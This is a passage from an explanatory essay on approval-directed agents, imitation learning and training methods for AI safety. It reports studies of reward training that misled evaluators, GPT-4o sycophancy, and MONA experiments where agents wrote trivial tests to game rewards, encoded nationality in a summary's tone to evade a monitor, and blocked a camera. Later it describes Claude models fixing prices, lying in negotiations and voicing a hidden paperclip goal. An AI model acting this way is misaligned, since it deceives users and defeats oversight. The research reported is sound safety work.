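The experiments used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even at the time. One read passages of around 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Thirty-five people judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Evaluators in both groups earned more when they judged correctly, and they didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reward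 training.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One learned from people's untimed judgments of similar arguments. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

| | Questions, untimed judgments | Questions, Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
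| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly changed. In the first column, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and even its wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator thought of. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test.

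This counts against Christiano's expectation that an apathetic overseer would just get a half-hearted agent and would soon notice its poor work. The evaluators were hurried, not apathetic, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540). Training still favored answers whose errors were hard to see, even though nobody deliberately approved of concealing errors.

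The experiment made the evaluators' job very hard, since reading one of the passages properly would take most people about 15 minutes. The setup also built in part of the programming result, because it rewarded models only for passing the two easiest available tests. Wen and colleagues chose those tests because their evaluators tended to check programs with simple tests. When they trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reward training in general.

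### When users liked the flattery

Sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, is a more familiar way to win approval without deserving it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

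The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no measurement of how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's standard tests of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. The release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the experts' impressions against the users' approval. It sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

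The expert testers were closer to Christiano's idea of an overseer than the users who pressed a button, since his definition depends on what a person would say on reflection. The episode therefore doesn't refute the definition, but it shows how tempting it is to use quick ratings instead, because they are more plentiful than reflective ones. A rough idea of what people approve of is enough to predict that they don't want their brains taken apart, but the episode also shows its limits, since someone who is angry may well approve of a reply that makes them angrier.

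### Rewarding each step for how it looks in advance

A chatbot can flatter someone in a single reply. An agent that works over many steps can also act early to secure a high rating later, for example by weakening the test used to judge its work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method that draws on approval-directed agents.

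Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for every reward that follows it, $r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$. For the action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, MONA gives credit only for

$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. She makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to her in advance. It gains nothing now from a step that would let it cheat later, unless that step also looks good to her.

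Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three tasks, using the same rewards for each step.

In the first task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't include checking whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. MONA's agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It got a lower training score than the ordinary agent but did better on good tests that neither had seen.

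Suppose an agent writes tests and then a program, with the test score weighted by 0.1 and the program score by 1. Careful tests score 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the agent's programs pass 60% of careful tests but every trivial one. The total score is 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 with careful tests and 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 with trivial ones, so ordinary training favors trivial tests. MONA uses only the test score for the first step, 0.09 versus 0.08, so it favors careful tests.

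The result depends on that small difference of 0.01. In an interview with David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, Filan (2025) pointed out that trivial tests can be correct, so a scorer based only on correctness would rate them as highly as careful ones, and MONA training would favor neither. Lindner said that the scorer probably also favored more comprehensive tests, and that the team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considered such a scorer a fair model of a human overseer, who might not spot the trick but would find ten identical tests odd. That seems reasonable, but it means the overseer must sense that something is wrong, even if she can't say what.

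In the second task, the model summarized a loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers made up the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. Each correct decision earned a reward of 1 and each wrong one earned −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

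The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It had learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's performance fell sharply. MONA's agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

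One experiment suggests that the monitor did not cause the ordinary agent to hide its reasoning. The researchers had reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the agent still hid nationality in the tone. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before training.

The third task was a small grid in which the agent pushes boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The designers wanted only one box in the hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. An agent trained with MONA pushed in only one box, and in another test MONA training stopped the cheating in an agent that had started out always cheating. But the approval in this game came from a program that knew the intended solution,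 so it was more reliable than a human overseer's approval is likely to be. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead by itself to do well, although there was usually some planning distance at which it did well without cheating.

### What the approval may depend on

The overseer's estimate must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this rule in the loan task. Instead of having the overseer judge each summary, they gave it to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval. The agent soon began encoding nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because the fixed copy reacted to the tone. Training one step at a time didn't help, because the approval itself now rewarded the cheating.

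This makes one of the paper's theorems less reassuring than it looks. The theorem is that MONA does at least as well as an expert, and so at least as well as a perfect imitation of the expert, if the approval for each action equals the reward that the expert would go on to earn after it. The trials with the fixed model provided something close to an accurate estimate of that reward. The theorem also measures performance by the reward that the agent might be exploiting, so a higher score than imitation isn't always an improvement.

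Giving the overseer expert help can bring back the same problem. She might, for example, open a prediction market on whether each loan summary will lead to a high reward. Traders who notice the hidden nationality would bet that it will, and she would then approve the summary without knowing why it would earn a high reward.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn strategies that its overseer wouldn't see the point of, even excellent ones. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, if not impossible, for a MONA agent to learn such a move. In the loan task, the score dropped from nearly perfect to about 0.4, as the designers wanted. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended against using MONA to train the systems of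 the time, because better monitoring would probably be enough. They intended it for systems whose behavior people can no longer check.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so it can't eliminate sycophancy. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that just listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers prevented this by penalizing long programs. They argue that people can catch such tricks more easily when the agent has to carry them out in one step. Designers can make the steps smaller, but then the agent can do less useful work in each one.

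Filan raises a deeper objection, which comes from the researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an agent has to write a book, and an overseer rates its first paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. She may picture a bestseller without realizing that it is propaganda for AI. Her approval then rewards the first step of a bad long-term plan, even though training looks only one step ahead. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that there are no guarantees, since the path to a disaster might look best to people at every step. They argue that ordinary training actively searches for such paths, while an agent trained their way would have to come across one by luck or have its own reasons for following it.

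### Help for the overseer, and a gentler search

The most common reply to these problems is to give the overseer help, usually from other AI systems. In the discussion of the blog post, one reader suggested that two models argue over which of two steps the agent should take next until they convince a human judge. The judge would give a low rating to any step she couldn't follow, even a correct one. Another participant recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action. An agent that clicked the wrong link while booking a restaurant would then get low approval at once, and the overseer would see too little of the future to reward a long scheme.

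Christiano also wants the overseer to see what the agent is thinking and why. This is different from asking the agent to explain itself, because the overseer would also have to check any explanation the agent writes to win approval. Farquhar and colleagues warn that allowing explanations can make cheating within a step more likely. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the question-answering model gave an argument with every answer, and it was the arguments that misled people.

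Looking inside the network avoids that problem, but it didn't help much in the same experiment. Wen and colleagues adapted a method that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behavior. It scored 99.3% at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code, on a measure where guessing gets 50%. It did little better than guessing on programs from their own model. This may be because the model had no hidden knowledge that its programs were wrong and had just learned to write the kind of program that people accept.

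An agent that searches hard for the action with the highest predicted rating also tends to pick one that it has overrated. This is the winner's curse, which affects best-of-N sampling too. Suppose that a thousand possible actions all deserve a rating of 0.5, and the agent's predictions have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction will average about 0.82, or about 0.99 with a million actions, although the chosen action is no better than the rest. If the director would overrate a few of the actions because their descriptions are misleading, the search will favor those too. Christiano notes that merely looking at an action chosen by such a search might distort a person's judgment. He reports that some researchers think this is reason enough to reject the approach.

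Christiano's answer is that the agent should also choose its internal steps by approval. The director wouldn't approve of a search for actions that fool her, so an agent that chose its internal steps this way wouldn't carry one out. This requires somebody to control how the agent thinks, but in a neural network, training shapes the internal steps and keeps whatever leads to high ratings. Christiano first thought that this kind of training, which searches over whole agents, probably couldn't produce an approval-directed one, but he later came to believe that it probably could. He called how to build one without introducing goals internally probably the most important question for further research.

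The agent could also search less hard. It could act as a quantilizer, sampling actions that clerks might take and picking at random from the tenth with the highest predicted ratings. In the example above, the chosen action's predicted rating would average about 0.68, however many actions the agent considered. The agent would be at most ten times as likely as a clerk to take a bad action that the director would overrate. But no clerk would compare 60,000 payments with the bank's records overnight, so the assistant would hardly ever do that either, even though the director would be delighted.

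## How far imitation limits capability

A perfect imitator does as well on average, by any measure, as the people it copies. In every situation it takes each action with the same probability as they do, so whole tasks also unfold with the same probabilities. If a clerk settles 92% of invoices on time, so does a perfect copy of her. Copying several people gives roughly their average. If three clerks settle 80%, 90% and 97% on time, and the imitator behaves like each of them a third of the time, it settles 89%, while a copy of the best clerk alone would settle 97%.

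Three different ceilings are involved here:

- **Quality.** Each of the imitator's decisions is about as good as the demonstrator's.
- **Speed and number.** There is one clerk, and she works at one speed for eight hours a day.
- **Learning.** Over months and years the clerk masters things that she couldn't do when the recording stopped.

Speed and number are the easiest ways to improve on the human being imitated, because a computer can run many fast copies. An assistant that imitates one clerk would rarely decide to check 60,000 old payments against the bank's records. But a manager can ask each of a thousand copies to check sixty payments, which is an ordinary request for a clerk. At five minutes per payment, the whole job takes 5,000 hours, and the copies finish it in five hours even at human speed.

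Faster thinking helps less when the work involves waiting. If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting for laboratory results, banks or other people, copies that think a thousand times faster can finish it at most five times faster. Extra copies of the same imitator also share its blind spots.

### Averaging out individual mistakes

The ceiling on quality is lower for one person than for a group that votes. Suppose three experts are each right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

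$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

If eleven independent experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 92% of the time. The gain disappears if the experts all make the same mistakes, and voting lowers accuracy if most of them are usually wrong. For example, the majority vote of three independent experts who are each right 40% of the time is right only about 35% of the time.

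*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an imitator of many people can take such a vote without anyone organizing one. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the good move, while the other 60% split evenly among ten different blunders. A faithful imitator plays the good move 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most likely move plays it every time, because each blunder has a probability of only 6%.

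A model's temperature setting controls how strongly it favors its most likely actions. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely actions, and close to zero the model almost always takes the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting, where each expert is equally likely to have supplied any example, an exact imitator can't beat the best expert, because its expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards. Lowering the temperature removes this limit if always taking the action that is most likely across all the experts earns a higher expected reward than the best expert does.

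They tested this on games from the website Lichess, using models of 50 million parameters that saw only the written moves, not the board. Each model learned from games by players rated up to a set limit, and the researchers estimated the model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent scores about 95% of the available points. The models exceeded the rating limit of the players they learned from only at low temperatures.

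For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. The model also chose Stockfish's top move more often, 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players do reasonably well until they make one serious blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

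The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. Consistent with this, the games that included stronger players showed less variety in positions common enough to measure. So in this experiment, averaging let models surpass the players they imitated, but only up to a rating of about 1500. The researchers also warn that their result isn't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

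A low temperature can make conduct better or worse. If the clerk rings before paying 95% of the time, the assistant always rings, and it never commits a theft that only one clerk in a thousand would commit. But if 60% of clerks round up their expense claims, the assistant always does so. The change in any single choice is at least limited. With $m$ possible actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least $1/m$, so always taking it makes it at most $m$ times as likely as before.

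Majority voting removes rare good ideas along with rare bad ones. If only one player in fifty sees a winning sacrifice, the majority will choose another move. A quantilizer can favor the sacrifice if the move scores well, but it improves only modestly on ordinary human performance.

### Copying a person who has help

Christiano proposed raising the limit on quality by making the demonstrator more capable, imitating her, and using the imitations to make her more capable again. He called this amplification.

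1. Developers train an imitator of a careful person who spends one hour on each question.
2. They give her ten copies of the imitator as assistants. She splits a harder question into parts, hands them out, checks the answers and combines them.
3. They train a new imitator to give the whole team's answer directly, without running the assistants.
4. They give her ten copies of the new imitator, and repeat.

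After one round, an answer represents 11 hours of human work, one from the person directing the team and ten from her assistants. After six rounds it represents about 1.1 million hours, as if that many people, organized in a hierarchy, had each spent an hour on it. Nobody has to write down a goal at any stage. The hope is that each team behaves acceptably because a well-meaning person directs it, and that each imitator does too because it copies such a team.

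This requires every round to preserve the good conduct of the one before, because later rounds build on whatever the copy does. If each round had a 1% chance of spoiling it, the chance of a failure somewhere in 20 rounds would be about 18%. Errors can also enter at many points within a single round. If one answer in a million were seriously corrupt, for example because it persuaded its reader to drop a safeguard, a pyramid of 1.1 million contributions would contain at least one such answer about 67% of the time. The person at each level can check what she receives, but she is most likely to pass on a wrong answer when it is persuasive.

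It is also doubtful that all difficult work can be split into short pieces. An auditor may need several weeks with a company's books before a payment strikes her as odd. In a pyramid of one-hour workers, nobody gets to know the books that well. The workers can leave notes for each other, but each reader has only an hour to understand them.

The copying step is also demanding, because the new imitator has to produce quickly what took a team many hours. If it can't, it faces the same problem as Christiano's block-stacking robot, which was too slow to match its human demonstrator.

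*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR AI, considers whether a system in training could exploit mistakes in the AI helpers that supervise it. It rates the imitative form of amplification as medium risk overall and ordinary behavior cloning as slightly lower, though it describes these ratings as subjective. For imitative amplification, it rates the trained system's ability to exploit its helpers as high but its incentive as low. The low incentive makes sense because an imitator improves its training score by matching the team's answer and gains nothing by fooling a helper.

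In 2025, Cole Wyeth, who considers amplification of this kind highly unstable, proposed another way to strengthen the demonstrator. A person with good values, the principal, takes advice from a slightly more intelligent advisor that she doesn't trust. She follows a protocol meant to ensure that, on average, the advice she uses can't harm her. Developers record what the pair does, train an imitator of the pair, and make that imitator the next principal.

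One of Wyeth's examples shows what such a protocol might do. The principal can take $6 or gamble on a number picked at random from ten. Each number pays either $10 or nothing, and she can't work out which. If the advisor proves that seven of the numbers pay, the gamble is worth at least $7 and she should take it. If the advisor proves it for only five, she should be wary, because the advisor may know that the other five don't pay and have kept quiet about them. But if she knows that the other five are too hard even for the advisor to work out, the advisor can't have left them out to mislead her. She can then assume that each has an even chance of paying, which makes the gamble worth $7.50, so she should take it.

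Real advice rarely comes with proofs. One reader objected that harm depends on human values, which are far too complicated for mathematical guarantees. Wyeth answered that the proof doesn't need to describe anyone's values if it holds for every possible principal. He acknowledges that designing the protocol is an open problem, and estimates a roughly 25% chance of catastrophic failure even if everything is done right.

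### Learning over months and years

Steven Byrnes objects mainly to the copying step in Wyeth's plan. He expects an imitator to capture what a person knows today, but not how she would master an unfamiliar field over the following months. If he is right, the first copy would lose more capability than the advice had added.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. If someone explains a topic to a language model, the model will usually have retained nothing by their next conversation. Better record-keeping would fix this forgetting, but Byrnes is concerned with a deeper kind of learning that notes can't replace. A 15-year-old couldn't do the work of the 35-year-old expert she might become, whatever notes she was given.

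The argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) starts with a program that learns the Atari game Breakout. The program knows nothing at first and improves by changing its own parameters over a million steps. Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learns from the whole run to predict the program's next move. The developers then freeze the transformer's parameters and let it play.

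A transformer trained to imitate a program that is learning to play a game may well copy the program's play at any stage covered by its training data. But to keep improving as the program would, it would have to work out the effect of a very long series of parameter changes without changing its own parameters. An ideal predictor that considered every possible program could find the learning program and run it, but a real transformer is limited to what a transformer with fixed parameters can compute. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to carry them out, and a system that does so is no longer learning by imitation.

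In the human case, he thinks an imitator can copy Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory. But he thinks it can't copy the learning that takes Joe from one to the other, at least not well enough to imitate someone who spends years building a field that is absent from the training data.

Commenters on the post replied that a language model can write notes to itself and then read them. Byrnes answers with an experiment that nobody has run, in which developers would remove all linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then give the trained model several linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that the model could not build on the textbooks, because each idea in them depends on others it has never absorbed, and that it would understand its own notes no better.

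His main critic in the comments agreed that current models would fail this test, but thought later ones might learn to write explanations suited to themselves, particularly if developers rewarded them for it. He also doubted that automating AI research would require learning on that scale, because much useful work builds on ideas the models already have.

Wyeth replied more directly that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person will learn too. He added that anyone who solves continual learning for other AI systems will probably have solved most of it for imitators. He and Byrnes tried to settle the matter by asking whether an imitator that had watched the chess program AlphaZero improve from beginner to grandmaster, at a rating of 2500, could continue by itself to 3500, far beyond any human. Wyeth first said it certainly could not. When he understood that Byrnes meant future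 imitators as well, he said it could, if it had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero does.

Byrnes and Wyeth came closest to agreement on a narrower case, in which designers could write down a family of learning methods that included the human one. Imitation could then, in principle, pick out the method that matched Joe. Byrnes asked why anyone would need Wyeth's protocol, since a million copies of Joe running at a hundred times his speed could work on AI safety directly. Wyeth replied that copying a person faithfully for a thousand years may be hard, since nobody has lived that long and it isn't clear what a correct copy would do.

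Safety depends mostly on the objective that drives the later learning. Byrnes imagines a Pac-Man player that imitates people who are kind to the ghosts. If its designers then let it keep learning from the game's score, it will soon stop being kind. Cohen and Hutter's argument for pure imitators would no longer apply to it, even if Byrnes is wrong about what transformers can do. A developer who let an imitator learn more in this way would need a separate argument that the result is safe.

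### What reward training adds

The best-known case of reward training going beyond imitation is in Go. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game by playing against itself, given only the rules. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

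Language models first learn to imitate human text, and it is less clear how much reinforcement learning adds to what they can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They let each model try a problem $k$ times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k.

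The number of attempts can determine whether a base model or a reward-trained model scores higher. In a hypothetical example, the base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Reward training raises the success rate on one to 60% but lowers the other to zero. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 1% and the trained model 30%. With 256 attempts, the base model has about a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model is almost certain to solve one and never solves the other, for an average of about 50%.

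Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. Two other trained models began nearly 30% ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind. The base models could also already have written the trained models' solutions. This agrees with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which only reweights what the reference model might do.

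Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' success. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get about 23% of the problems right with 256 attempts at each. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, and for five of six AIME problems. The samples are small, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

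Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain how common training methods produce this result. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training reinforces an attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}.$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ is the group's average, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 256 tries will fail all eight attempts in a group about 97% of the time, so it rarely learns from the problems that could improve it most.

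Cai and colleagues' remedy is to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, show the model a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty of them, and then continue with reward training. They did this three times with each of five small models. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. They also cite more optimistic studies, in which reward training improved the reasoning itself and not just the final answers, or long and carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve.

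In Cai and colleagues' result, the model learned new methods by imitating a teacher's solutions, and reward training made those methods reliable. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model can gain new abilities by imitating a stronger one. Developers could use this to improve imitators, but it weakens the case for safety. A model that copies a reward-trained AI takes its conduct from that AI, so the argument that no human has ever taken over the world does not apply to it.

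Even if reward training only reweights what a base model might do, it can greatly improve performance on long tasks. Suppose it raises the success rate of each step from 90% to 99%, without enabling any step that the base model could not already do. On a task of 200 steps, the trained model succeeds about 13% of the time. The base model succeeds about once in 1.4 billion attempts, so for practical purposes it cannot do the task. If someone can check each step, however, the base model reaches 99% per step with two tries. The value of reward training therefore depends a good deal on how easily people or programs can check the work along the way.

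Yue and Cai and their colleagues tested models that were small even at the time, and the best systems are now far more capable. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. OpenAI's later models have scored at least several times as high.

That improvement makes a low limit on what current training methods can achieve unlikely, but it doesn't show where the ability came from. OpenAI uses reward training on its latest models, but it may also have used a better base model, more computing power or better data. To separate these causes, someone would have to give the base model thousands of attempts at the same problems, and no such test appears to be public.

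### The price of staying with imitation

How much a developer would lose by selling only imitators depends on the kind of work. Where a program can check the result, the loss is mostly the cost of extra computing. If an attempt costs 5p and the imitator needs a hundred attempts, the total is £5, which is cheap for fixing a software fault that would take an engineer a day. At the same rate, an assistant that handles 300 emails a day would cost £1,500 a day, which is expensive. Somebody would also have to pick the good reply out of a hundred for each email, because there is no automatic check.

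On long tasks with no checks along the way, no realistic number of attempts would close the gap. Companies would most like to hand over these tasks, such as running a project for a month. Customers would notice the difference, so a developer who accepted it while competitors did not would probably lose business to them. Cohen and Hutter want rules that restrict long-term planners but not imitators, which would reduce this disadvantage.

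The limit on learning puts an imitator at little disadvantage for now, because competing systems mostly can't learn on the job either. That could change quickly if someone finds a method that works. A competing system might then spend a year becoming an expert on one company's affairs, while the imitator gained only a longer file of notes.

The case for imitators is stronger for work that needs many hours of competent effort but no exceptional insight. Ten thousand copies of a good researcher, each working at ten times human speed, would do 100,000 years of research in a year. They could test software, check proofs, reproduce published experiments and review what other AI systems have done. They suit the last job particularly well, because a reviewer with hidden goals could do so much damage. But they would share the original researcher's blind spots, and many of their experiments would still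 take as long as anyone else's.

Wyeth calls faithful, fast copies of a human researcher a very promising path, but he worries that this path is too slow. The smartest reward-trained models could probably run just as fast and would also be more capable. He hopes the copies would at least solve the alignment problem before the difference in capability mattered. That difference matters more when the work has an opponent. A thousand human-level auditors are useful whatever other systems exist, but the same number of human-level security engineers may not be enough to protect a bank from attackers who use more capable systems.

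## What language models have inherited from human text, good and bad

A language model starts out imitating the huge number of people who wrote its training text, including accountants, judges, fraudsters, bullies and novelists. Whereas the accounts clerk is a single demonstrator with her own habits, a base model learns to continue what any of these people might have written.

The text so far determines whose behavior the model imitates. A base model will probably continue with a phone call to the supplier if Friday's email appears in a leaflet on preventing fraud, but may well have the clerk pay if the email appears in a crime novel. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a story completed by a base model, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. David has wanted the job for months, so he gives her a lukewarm reference.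 To write this, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. It also has to show David behaving badly, because people in his position sometimes do.

A base model can serve as a crude assistant. In 2021, Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, and the model continued the pattern. Even a model with extensive further training goes back to continuing documents when the conversation format is missing. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", it treated them as part of a programmer's file and filled in the rest of its settings.

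### One character out of many

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, which are characters with their own traits and aims. These personas are based on real people, fictional people, and real and fictional AIs. On this view, post-training, which is everything developers do after pretraining, leaves this arrangement largely intact and refines one persona, called the Assistant, which is the character users mostly talk to. The model is like an author, and asking whether an assistant is honest is asking about a character.

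Some of the evidence comes from how models generalize. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Other evidence comes from odd behavior. A Claude model running a vending machine promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. It's hard to see why developers would reward that claim, but a human shopkeeper might say something like it.

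Researchers have found a direction in models' internal activity that separates Assistant-like characters from others. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans.

Some behavior fits the account less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly worked out that it does, answered no, then apologized and changed its answer to yes. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is like an author with limited skill who portrays the character badly. They may be right, but the account becomes hard to test if bad writing can explain any behavior that isn't humanlike.

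They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the character explains. At one extreme, the model is an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask (a "shoggoth", after a monster in horror fiction). At the other, the model has no goals and runs the character the way an operating system runs a program.

One experiment rules out the idea that a trained assistant is still a pure predictor. Researchers wrote a user's message that offered the Assistant a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a seriously harmful task if it landed tails, and they stopped the message just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model gave the two results roughly equal probability. The Assistant's preferences affected a prediction of what somebody else would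 write. The experiment can't show whether this happened because the model itself has preferences or because the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes.

Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not find that their account became a worse guide to assistants' behavior. This was their impression, not a measured result, and they think the account could become much less useful as training grows further.

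### Human faults and fictional machines

Characters that language models learn from human writing can have human faults. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximize profit. According to Marks and colleagues, it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs, as some human managers have done. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a brief period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments.

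The Assistant is also an AI, and a lot of fiction about AI features dangerous machines. When experimenters started Claude Opus 4's written reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training gave the model this goal, and think the goal came from such writing.

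Serious writing about AI could have a similar effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that experts tend to discuss how easily users can trick chatbots into misbehaving, and to a lesser extent how AIs cheat or seek power. A model entering post-training might therefore play the Assistant as a sincere helper or as a deceiver who behaves well for now. Both characters would give the same answers in training, so training couldn't correct the wrong choice. This resembles the worry about a planner that hides during training, but the planner wouldn't have to arise in some unusual way, because the model can already write such a character.

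In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way training text portrays AI affects how a model behaves. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from ordinary web text and one from text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, behaving badly for one model and well for the other. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then told each model it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. Only some of the scenarios involved situations covered in the added documents.

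| Training text | Bad choices, situations the documents covered | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

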